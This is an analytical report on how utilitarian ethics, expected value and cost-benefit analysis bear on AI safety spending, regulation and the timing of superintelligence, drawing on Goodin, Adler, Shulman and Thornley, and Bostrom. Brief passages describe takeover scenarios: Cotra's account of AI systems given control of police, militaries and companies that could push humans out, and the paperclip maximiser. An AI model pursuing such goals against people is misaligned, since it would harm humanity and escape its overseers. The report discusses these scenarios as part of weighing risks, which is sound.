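# Consequentialist and Utilitarian Reasoning in AI Safety Priorities and Policy Analysis

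## Consequentialism, utilitarianism and cost-benefit analysis

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act or policy is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. Utilitarians, who hold the best-known form of this view, measure outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, or how well their lives go for them, and count everyone impartially. Cost-benefit analysis is a practical method, not a moral theory, in which an analyst adds up a policy's gains and losses in money and compares the totals. All three come up in arguments about AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because the people setting its priorities must compare harms that differ enormously in size and likelihood.

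### The harms and the decisions

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 AI risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. Its seven areas cover risks such as discrimination, privacy violations, misinformation and weapons development. IISD, a sustainable development research institute, summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, using three broader categories: malicious use, malfunctions (including losing control of a system), and systemic effects such as those on jobs and human autonomy.

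Some of these harms are already routine. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for that review, describes growing use of deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) for fraud and scams. The MIT AI Risk Repository shows that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of reported AI incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. Because the data cover only reported incidents and were classified by an AI pipeline, they don't measure how much fraud there was.

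Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, collects several accounts of how AI might cause the most extreme harm, human extinction. In one, from the research analyst Ajeya Cotra, people gradually put AI systems in charge of the police, the military and the biggest companies. If those systems had the goal of pushing humans out, they would then have many ways to do it. Experts disagree sharply about whether anything like this is plausible.

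With harms this varied, four decisions recur. Funders must choose which AI risks to work on, and funders or governments must choose how much to spend. Regulators must decide whether to adopt particular rules, such as requiring developers to test a model before release. Someone must also decide whether to delay AI development itself.

Even the choice of risks is contentious. In a position paper criticizing the focus on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), AlgorithmWatch says proponents reason that a real possibility of extinction outweighs every other problem, so preventing it comes first. It sees the same priority in funding and cites the grants OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman systems (getting them to act as people intend).

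*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers whether to delay superintelligence and compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom's models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But he evaluates outcomes from the standpoint of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die. An analyst who also counts people not yet born may get a very different answer from the same forecasts.

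### Utilitarianism in parts

So a good deal depends on what exactly one adds up. Utilitarianism looks like a single idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks its classic version into eleven claims. Four parts are enough for most purposes:

- Outcomes alone determine what is right. A promise made last year matters only through the effects of breaking it now.
- Welfare is what matters in outcomes.
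- Everyone counts equally, so a given benefit has the same value whoever receives it.
- The value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it.

The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misstates the last part. If a policy gives 90 people one unit of welfare each and takes ten units from each of ten others, most people gain, but total welfare falls by ten, so a utilitarian would oppose the policy.

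Most pairs of the eleven claims are logically independent, so a person can consistently keep some and drop others. Someone who drops the first part can still care a great deal about outcomes while holding that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Philosophers call such a prohibition a side constraint.

A consequentialist who drops the second part can value things besides welfare, such as knowledge, freedom or friendship. The usual argument for doing so is Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, which gives its users all the pleasure of friends and achievements without any real ones. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than pleasure. This affects what counts as a harm from AI. For example, if a company secretly uses AI to profile people who never find out and never suffer for it, a consequentialist who values privacy for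 its own sake counts this as a harm, while one who counts only pleasure and pain does not.

Those who accept the second part also disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists say it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Others say a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. The preference account has a weakness, since people sometimes want things out of ignorance or illness. But it is closer than hedonism to cost-benefit analysis, which also starts from what people want.

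Prioritarians drop the third part and hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) states the difference formally. For two people with welfare w₁ and w₂, a utilitarian scores an outcome as w₁ + w₂, while a prioritarian scores it as g(w₁) + g(w₂). The function g always rises, but more and more slowly, so an extra unit of welfare adds more to the score when it goes to someone who has little.

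The standard example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined choosing a home for two children. The suburb is better for the healthy child, while the city gives the other, who has a serious condition, access to treatment. Parfit assigned numbers to this example in the lecture that made prioritarianism prominent. The first three rows below use those numbers, and the last two apply two possible choices of g.

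| | City | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| First child's welfare | 20 | 25 |
| Second child's welfare | 10 | 9 |
| Utilitarian sum | 30 | 34 |
| Prioritarian sum, g(w) = √w | 7.63 | 8.00 |
| Prioritarian sum, g(w) = −1/w | −0.150 | −0.151 |

The utilitarian picks the suburb. So does the mild prioritarian who uses square roots, because the healthy child gains five units and the sick child loses only one. A prioritarian who uses a more sharply curved function can favor the city, but only by a tiny margin. Prioritarianism is a family of views, so an official's promise to give priority to the worst off doesn't determine a policy until the official specifies how much priority.

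Other people drop the fourth part and don't sum. Under leximin, for example, the analyst first compares the worst-off person in each outcome and looks at anyone else only to break a tie. The analyst then ranks the city above the suburb because the worst-off person is at ten in the city and nine in the suburb, however much the healthy child would have gained in the suburb.

The parts of utilitarianism are separable, so an objection to one does not refute the others. For example, showing that utilitarians neglect the worst off gives a reason to put more weight on the welfare of the worst off, but not to stop comparing outcomes. Utilitarianism can also serve as a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) or as a decision procedure (how someone actually chooses), and a person can accept it as one without accepting it as the other.

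### Expected value

Classic utilitarians judged an act by its actual consequences. Nobody knows these when making a decision, so in practice people who reason this way use expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. The first is certain to prevent 20 deaths. The second has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and otherwise achieves nothing. The first project's expected value is 20 deaths prevented, and the second's is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. By this measure the foundation should fund the second project, even though it will most likely fail.

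This small case shows most of what people find attractive and worrying about the method. The second project wins partly because the harm is so large. Whether the value of prevention should keep rising in proportion to the size of the harm is the question of scope sensitivity. The result also depends on the 1 in 100 chance. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected number falls to five and the first project is four times better.

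Ethics Unwrapped makes the related complaint that there is too little measurable, confirmed evidence about the likely benefits and harms of AI as a whole for a properly informed utilitarian judgement on whether to keep developing it at the current speed. This is a fair objection to waiting for certainty but a weaker one to expected value, which is meant for cases where facts are missing and often doesn't require a precise forecast. The foundation above needs to know only whether the second project's chance of success is higher than 0.4%, because 0.004 × 5,000 = 20. For some AI risks, though, people may not be able to agree even on whether the probability is above a threshold like this.

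### Putting benefits in money

The foundation's choice was simple in one respect because both projects prevented deaths. A regulator usually has to weigh deaths against costs in dollars, which requires a common unit.

Economists value a benefit, such as a slightly lower risk of dying, by willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up for it. They infer this from surveys and from behaviour, such as what people spend on smoke detectors or car safety options.

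The value of a statistical life is what people are willing to pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay $100 each, on average, to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The OECD describes the same step as dividing the payment by the change in risk, and $100 divided by 1/100,000 is also $10 million.

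EPA states that the figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a known individual, and most people would presumably pay far more for that. Federal agencies also use different figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of each analysis.

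An analyst can use such values to total a rule's benefits and costs. The rule passes the test if its benefits are larger, but some people will still be worse off. Passing means only that the winners gain enough that they could, in principle, compensate the losers and still be better off, though they don't have to do so.

Cost-benefit analysis and utilitarianism both add up outcomes across people, but cost-benefit analysis counts dollars and utilitarianism counts welfare. A rule that is worth $30 million to well-off consumers and costs low-paid workers $20 million passes the benefit-cost test by $10 million. A utilitarian might well oppose it, since a dollar usually makes more difference to someone who has less money. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, would have a further reason to oppose it. The EPA says that the test leaves out how benefits and costs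 are distributed among people and that policymakers need other information alongside it.

Some officials now doubt the pricing step too. *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that in January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean air rules avoid by cutting fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the agency will still quantify the cuts in emissions while it considers other techniques, and that critics have attacked the change fiercely. The agency still has to decide whether a given cut in pollution is worth its cost, but without a stated value for these health benefits that outsiders can check.

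### Utilitarian machines and the people who set priorities

In writing about AI, the word "consequentialist" often describes a machine. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses it for any system that chooses actions based on the outcomes it predicts. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist in this sense, and so is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Neither has a moral theory, and the paperclip maker is dangerous because it plans well and its goal gives no weight to anyone's welfare.

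Other research examines the moral judgements AI models give. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model answered alone, and then copies of it discussed the same dilemmas in pairs or threes over six rounds. In groups, the models rated it more acceptable to harm one person directly to benefit many, such as by pushing someone to their death to save five. The researchers found no significant change when the harm was indirect, as with flipping a switch. The results don't show how a foundation should divide its grants, but a hospital that wants several AI agents to confer about patients would have good reason to repeat the test on newer models, since the ones tested are now old.

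It is easy to confuse what people at AI companies believe with what AI systems will value. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that many people at these companies lean towards utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for the sake of a future full of blissful AIs. Its evidence on how common such views are includes one researcher's estimate, not a survey result: Andrew Critch puts the share of AI professionals who are comfortable with extinction, because they expect AI to be morally superior, at about 10%. The commentary then moves from staff beliefs to the values of AI systems, and ends by urging that AI should not follow utilitarianism.

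A utilitarian could train a model to keep firm rules, expecting better results that way, and a company with no utilitarians could release a model that gives utilitarian answers. A civil servant who compares two AI regulations by multiplying probabilities by deaths may not think models should do either, and may not be a utilitarian. This report is about the civil servants, funders and advisers who reason this way about which AI risks justify spending, regulation or delay.

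## Holding utilitarianism as a moral theory or using it to analyse policy

Utilitarianism is a theory of what makes acts right, which is different from a method for choosing between them. A civil servant can therefore multiply the probability of each outcome by the deaths it would cause without being a utilitarian, and a utilitarian can refuse to make such calculations.

### What makes an act right and how to choose one

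Utilitarianism as a moral theory is a criterion of rightness, while utilitarianism as a method of policy analysis is a decision procedure. An investor might similarly define the best portfolio as the one that will have earned the most in thirty years. The standard is clear, but nobody can follow it as an instruction, and the investor will probably get closer to it by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

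Act utilitarians hold that an act is right if no alternative would produce more total welfare. Critics object that nobody could live this way, since working out how every option would affect everyone would leave no time to act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such critics don't distinguish sharply enough between how to decide what to do and what makes an act right. Their objection may show that act utilitarianism is a bad way to make decisions, but the theory could still be correct about what makes acts right.

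*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) applies the distinction to personal life. Railton imagines a husband, Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she seems low, although the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. The trip may be wrong by a consequentialist standard. But Juan may still have the character a consequentialist would want, because people with deep attachments may do more good over a lifetime than people who weigh the consequences of every choice. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living a life with good outcomes, but not to any particular way of making decisions.

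R. M. Hare's version, set out in *Moral Thinking* (1981), has two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned early, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians about which principles to adopt and what to do when principles conflict. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) classifies both Hare's and Railton's views as indirect utilitarianism.

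Utilitarians often have utilitarian reasons not to calculate. For most policy analysts, the question is whether someone who rejects utilitarianism, or has no view on it, still has good reasons to calculate.

### Calculating in public office

Goodin (1995), in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, argues that the features that make utilitarianism unattractive in private life are the ones we want in public officials. A good father cares more about his daughter than about a stranger, but a minister who steers contracts to his daughter is corrupt. We would be hurt to learn that a friend had calculated the effects of every kindness in advance, but an official who doesn't think about effects is irresponsible. Goodin borrows Hare's example of the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956. On this view, the worst criticism of the attack was that the two governments acted so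 unthinkingly.

Goodin's other argument is that officials know too little to seek the best result in each case. When a government makes seat belts compulsory, a few people who would otherwise have been thrown clear will die trapped in burning cars. Officials can't tell who these people will be, only that belts will save far more people than they kill, and they have to act through a law that applies to everyone. An official with utilitarian leanings therefore has to choose general rules by their expected effects. Similarly, a rule that makes AI developers test their models before release would delay some harmless models, and nobody could say in advance which ones.

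I think this establishes that officials should be impartial and care about consequences, but not that they should care about nothing else. Someone who thinks citizens have rights against the state can accept everything in the last two paragraphs. Goodin also doesn't offer a way to be a utilitarian only in public office. Utilitarianism contains no grounds for limiting where it applies, so Goodin says it would be a serious and perhaps fatal flaw if the theory turned out to be credible only in public affairs. In Goodin's account, officials are utilitarians in private life too, but they follow rules and habits there.

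### Williams's "Government House" objection

If the true moral standard and the rules people live by can differ, somebody has to know that they do. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, accepted that enlightened rulers might govern by utilitarian principles that their subjects didn't know about. Bernard Williams objected to this arrangement, which critics call "Government House" utilitarianism after the residence of a colonial governor. An elite does the moral reasoning and everyone else gets a simplified code, so people can't dispute the actual reasons for the policies they live under.

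This could easily happen with AI. Suppose a ministry believed that a small chance of human extinction outweighed every other concern, but told the public that its new rules were about fraud and deepfakes. Citizens might like the rules, but they would have had no chance to challenge the belief that led to them.

Goodin accepts the label for his own view but rejects the secrecy associated with it. Government policies are general and last a long time, so people find out about them. Hanging an innocent man to calm a mob might save lives once, if nobody learned of it. As a policy, it would soon become known, and everyone would worry about being next. It would also weaken the deterrent against crime, because innocence would no longer guarantee safety from punishment. Utilitarian officials must therefore look for policies that still do good once everyone knows about them.

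This reply is good for standing policies but weaker for a single decision that might really stay secret. Goodin admits that a utilitarian can't rule out secrecy before calculating the consequences. Someone who thinks governments owe citizens their real reasons can reject it without that calculation. In practice, published analysis gives some protection whichever theory officials hold. For example, anyone can look up the value that the US Department of Transportation puts on a statistical life and dispute it.

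### Cost-benefit analysis as a rough proxy

Adler and Posner (1999), in *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, give the argument that a non-utilitarian analyst needs. Economists had usually defended cost-benefit analysis on the grounds that the winners from a policy could in principle compensate the losers. Adler and Posner reject this defence because a worker who loses her job gains nothing from compensation she never receives.

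The compensation test also has a logical problem. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that it can rank one allocation above another and then, when applied again, reverse the ranking (editors' notes to Abrahamson and Jitendranath, 2023, *What Public Policy Can Be*, an interview with Adler).

Adler and Posner treat cost-benefit analysis purely as a decision procedure, and judge it by how well it serves people's overall well-being. Every procedure leads to some mistakes and costs money to run, so they think an agency should use the one with the lowest total of harm from mistakes and running costs. They argue that cost-benefit analysis usually does better than the alternatives, including rules that cut a risk as far as is feasible and direct comparisons of different people's welfare.

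Cost-benefit analysis is comparable to body mass index, which is quick to calculate but misclassifies some athletes. A doctor can find the index useful without believing that health consists in having a certain ratio of weight to height. But the errors of cost-benefit analysis can be serious. Writing for the D.C. Bar, Adler points out that some people who will die young under rules that pass a cost-benefit test would have lived much longer under other rules. A policy can badly harm these people and still raise overall well-being.

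On this account the method suits anyone who thinks that a government should care about its citizens' overall well-being, even if it should also care about fairness, rights or other things. Adler and Posner call this position weak welfarism. An official who believes that companies must not expose people to serious danger without their consent still needs to know whether a testing rule would prevent ten deaths or ten thousand, and what it would cost. The analysis gives her those figures, but she can still reject a policy it favours if that policy violates a right.

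A committed utilitarian, on the other hand, should sometimes put cost-benefit analysis aside. Adler and Posner say that agencies should adjust or drop it when a project affects people with very unequal wealth, when people know little about the project's consequences, or when their preferences are otherwise a poor guide to what is good for them. Lack of information is an obvious problem with AI. If most people have never thought about how an AI system might help someone make a pathogen, a survey of what they would pay to prevent that measures very little.

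Adler has since moved further away from cost-benefit analysis and worked on social welfare functions, which rank policies by people's estimated well-being instead of by money. In the interview, Adler explains this later work by saying that "we could do even better than cost-benefit analysis". The 1999 defence rested on a comparison with the alternatives, so it would fail if there were a better one.

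### Where the tool and the theory disagree

Standard cost-benefit analysis differs from utilitarianism in at least five ways:

- It counts money instead of welfare.
- It relies on what people would pay given what they now know and want, which may not be what would make their lives go better.
- It often counts only the residents of one country, while a utilitarian counts everyone. There are exceptions: the Biden administration included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage done by carbon emissions.
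- It discounts later benefits, including lives saved. Most utilitarians think that a given amount of welfare matters equally whenever it occurs.
- It gives little weight to people who may never exist, because its prices come from people who are alive now. Many utilitarians count possible future people in full, though Goodin prefers a version that takes the actual population as given.

Measuring a policy's costs and benefits in money can matter a lot. Suppose a policy gives $100 to someone who earns $10,000 a year and imposes a $150 cost on someone who earns $100,000. It fails the money test because its costs exceed its benefits by $50.

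To compare welfare, an analyst needs an assumption about how welfare rises with income. Analysts often assume that it rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 1% raise does everyone the same amount of good. The poorer person's welfare then rises by ln(10,100/10,000), and the richer person's falls by ln(100,000/99,850).

| | Earns $10,000 | Earns $100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in income | +$100 | −$150 | −$50 |
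| Change in welfare | +0.00995 | −0.00150 | +0.00845 |

Total welfare rises, because the poorer person gains 1% of her income and the richer one loses only 0.15%. The richer person would have to lose about $990 before the total fell.

Analysts can get nearly the same answer by weighting the dollar gains and losses. If welfare is logarithmic in income, a small sum is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. The weighted total is 10 × $100 − $150, or a gain of $850 in the richer person's dollars. Nobody knows whether ten is the right weight, but the policy raises total welfare as long as a dollar does more than one and a half times as much good for the poorer person as for the richer one.

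In *A Better Calculus for Regulators*, Adler (2017) recommends that regulators switch to a social welfare function, which builds in corrections like this one. As far as Adler knew, no US regulatory agency had ever used one. Official British guidance already told analysts to apply distributional weights, which can produce nearly the same result.

Some economists think that regulators should leave distribution to the tax system. In the example, the government could drop the policy and move $120 from the richer person to the poorer one. Both would be better off than under the policy, which gives the poorer person $100 and costs the richer one $150. This is a good argument if the transfer happens. But taxes also have costs, and if a regulator rejects the policy hoping for a transfer that parliament never approves, the poorer person ends up worse off than under the policy.

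### Does longtermism ask too much of governments?

In policy analysis of catastrophes, the weight given to people who may never exist can matter far more than the difference between rich and poor. Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many want governments to spend much more on preventing disasters from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also want more spending, but they think governments should base it on ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

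The best-known longtermist argument is that the future could contain an enormous number of people, their lives would probably be good, and it is better if there are more good lives, so it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives in expectation. If a government priced each life at $10 million, it should be willing to pay $10 trillion for this reduction. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against combining their own assumptions about the future with the spending thresholds of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

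They also describe what a government that acted on the argument might do. It could pay researchers large salaries not to develop technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would be permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Strict limits on technology might also deprive people now alive of some cures for disease.

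Shulman and Thornley then argue that no democracy could adopt and keep such a policy, because most voters would stop supporting the government. They offer no polling on this, but it is hard to imagine voters giving up their pensions for underground colonies.

Cost-benefit analysis is much easier to accept. It starts from what citizens would pay, and US agencies already use it. On Shulman and Thornley's estimates, it also justifies far more spending on catastrophes than the US government now does, even counting only the benefits to Americans alive today. They admit that this justification hasn't been enough so far. People find disasters on this scale hard to take in, and anyone who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden but gets a tiny share of the benefit.

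Their last premise is that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. They give two main reasons. First, many of the best ways to reduce existential risk, such as research on AI safety, are also cheap ways to save lives soon, so cost-benefit analysis supports them. Second, extra spending has steeply diminishing returns, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove.

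### Would ordinary analysis buy almost as much safety?

Shulman and Thornley illustrate diminishing returns with made-up figures. In their example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

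Returns diminish in these figures, but that alone doesn't establish that the ordinary policy would achieve "almost as much" as the longtermist one. If only one of the two measures passed the cost-benefit test, the ordinary policy would remove 0.5 points of risk and the longtermist policy 0.75, so the ordinary policy would achieve two thirds as much. If there were four such measures and three passed, it would achieve about 93% as much. The premise therefore depends mostly on which measures fail the test and how effective those are. Shulman and Thornley say that the failing measures are much less effective. Their graph illustrates this, but it isn't to scale and they call the positions on it provisional.

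I doubt the premise most in the case of AI. The AI measures in their package are research on safety and governance, costing up to $10 billion over the decade, and would probably pass a cost-benefit test. But the most effective way to lower the risk might turn out to be a long delay in building the most powerful systems. People alive today would then lose years of better medicine and higher incomes, while most of the people who might benefit don't exist yet. In Bostrom's models, which count only existing people, going ahead is often the better choice, while a longtermist might want to wait for decades. If delay matters that much, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may leave a large part of the risk in place.

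AI could kill people who are alive now, which gives an ordinary analyst a reason to support some delay. How much delay depends on forecasts that nobody can make with confidence. Shulman and Thornley also rely on many cheap opportunities to reduce risk still being available. For AI, their evidence is that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of global catastrophe. That figure is based on an estimate for 2020, so it is weak evidence of how many cheap opportunities remain today.

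Shulman and Thornley agree that ordinary analysis has one real gap. Refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild do badly in it, because they would save few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley propose also counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. This has some precedent. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it noted that the rule would be worth its cost even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies on average to help those who do.

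If each American would contribute $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges, but the $5 is only a supposition. Shulman and Thornley's evidence that people might care enough comes from surveys of moral opinion. In one, the share of respondents who thought human extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that a few people survive, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about the long term. Respondents paid nothing to give that answer, and they might feel differently about a tax.

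Even a small gap in percentage points can look very large to a strong longtermist. On the invented figures above, each one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction saves a million expected lives, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point amounts to a billion. She could still accept the compromise as the best result available, because governments will never adopt the more ambitious policy, but she wouldn't agree that it achieves almost as much.

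### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* supplied many of Shulman and Thornley's risk estimates, objected to the overshoot argument in an online discussion of the paper. He said that many moral views treat it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity. Someone might feel bound by a partnership that goes back 10,000 generations, and that idea does not require ruinous sacrifices.

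Ord also denied that impartial concern for future people leads to extreme policies. Most people believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or place of birth, but few conclude that a government may demand vast sacrifices from its citizens for the sake of foreigners. A longtermist can likewise accept limits on what people must give up, and stricter limits on what a government may force them to give up. She can also reject extreme policies because she is unsure of her moral theory or because they aren't politically feasible. Ord suggested that the world multiply its spending on existential risks by at least 100, and perhaps eventually spend 1% of gross world product on them. He thought this wasn't very different from Shulman and Thornley's proposal of $400 billion, which is about 2% of annual US output.

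The authors replied that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which appeals to the enormous number of future lives. They agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but worried that these give a government no way to decide how much an intervention must reduce risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. They also pointed out that their $400 billion covers ten years. On Ord's figures, that is about 0.2% of US output a year, so Ord's long-term target is a share of income about five times as large.

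I think Ord is right that a longtermist doesn't have to endorse extreme policies. Those policies follow when a government uses one account of what makes outcomes good directly as its decision procedure, with no limits on what it may demand. A longtermist could keep the theory and let the government decide by cost-benefit analysis, much as Juan keeps his moral standard and still visits his wife. But a budget office needs a number. It can't decide whether to fund a $2 billion programme just from the claim that extinction is especially bad. Cost-benefit analysis gives it a number to use, even though that number may be wrong.

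Another participant in the discussion thought it something of a straw man to suggest that governments must either ignore future generations or weigh every effect on them as total utilitarians do. The authors answered that they were proposing a standard for funding, and that people could argue for meeting it on any grounds. They want longtermists to commit to not pushing governments beyond that standard, because the rest of the public might fear that longtermists would go too far.

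Shulman and Thornley extend this commitment to what longtermists say in private. They argue that longtermists should not support cost-benefit analysis in public while quietly lobbying for more than it would justify, partly because longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want. This partly answers Williams, since officials and the public would be arguing over the same published test. A longtermist who accepted the commitment only because it was useful might abandon it when it no longer was, which is why Shulman and Thornley would like governments to write the test into law.

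None of this binds a private foundation in the same way, because it spends its own money rather than taxpayers' and can fund refuges that voters wouldn't. But it also has to ask whether a project would do more good than other uses of the money, which is a harder test than whether the benefits exceed the costs. A grant for AI safety could easily pass the cost-benefit test and still do less good than the same money spent on malaria.

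## Deciding whose welfare counts

Anyone who adds up a policy's effects must first decide whose welfare to include. For a seat belt rule, the choice rarely matters, because nearly everyone the rule affects is already alive or soon will be. But on whether to delay superintelligence, two analysts using the same method and forecasts can give dates more than a century apart if they disagree about whose welfare to include.

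On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, which in this debate usually means people already alive. On an impersonal view, good lives add value to an outcome, including the lives of people who may never exist. If everyone died painlessly tonight, people with either view would count about eight billion lives cut short, but those with an impersonal view would also count everyone who could have lived afterwards.

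### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an apparent reason to settle space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, settling them a century later would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second of delay. A utilitarian might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technology.

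Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay would use up a tiny part of the time available. An existential catastrophe, which ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential, would lose all of it.

Suppose a civilisation that survives could last a billion years, with each year as good as any other. A delay of ten million years would then lose 1% of the future's value. Raising the chance of survival from 98% to 99% would about make up for that loss, since 0.99 × 990 million is roughly 0.98 × 1,000 million. Raising it from 50% to 51% would make up for a delay of almost 20 million years, because one percentage point is a larger fraction of 50% than of 98%.

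This works only if nothing else destroys humanity during the wait. If other dangers had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the same improvement from 98% to 99% would justify a delay of about 10,000 years instead of ten million, which is still far longer than anyone proposes to delay AI.

The 2003 paper also considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction would cut perhaps 40 years from each existing life, which is terrible but comparable to other great problems such as poverty and disease. Advanced technology could also greatly extend the lives of people now alive, but only if it arrived before they died. This utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first, whereas one with an impersonal view should always choose safety over speed.

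### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom worked out this second case in detail in the 2026 paper that compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. Its simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it.

Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. If superintelligence is launched successfully, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds die each year, and someone who always faced that risk would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

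Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise again to 67% if those 60 years were twice as good as life is now.

The 97% depends heavily on the assumption that a successful launch brings the medicine. If there is only a 10% chance of that, and people otherwise still have 40 years, life expectancy after a successful launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit falls to 77%. With a 1% chance it falls to 25%. The same figures apply if the medicine certainly works but reaches only 10% or 1% of people, as might happen if the rich kept it for themselves.

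In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. Some readers objected that AI might instead leave people in permanent servitude, perhaps to whoever controls it. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the limit would be about 49%.

### How long to wait

Someone who would choose a dangerous operation over none might still wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore adds safety research to his analysis. The research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime.

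Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the launch happens now, a person has a 50% chance of reaching the much longer life. If it happens a year from now, the chance is 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6%, so waiting is better. But once the risk is down to 15%, waiting another year lowers it by only 1.5 percentage points, and the person's chance drops from 85% to about 84%. The best time to launch is 9.4 years from now, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

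In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk already starts below this level, launching at once is best. The level is about 69% if research removes 1% of the risk each year, 19% if it removes 10%, and 3% if it removes half. Very slow progress favors an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also leads to a fairly early launch, because the risk soon becomes small. The longest waits come when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

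Discounting and quality of life change these results. The table gives Bostrom's figures for the best delay, first with all years counted equally, then with later years discounted by 3% a year, and finally with the same discount and life after the launch assumed to be twice as good as life before it.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | No discount | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
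| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once |
| 50%, falling by 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80%, falling by 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

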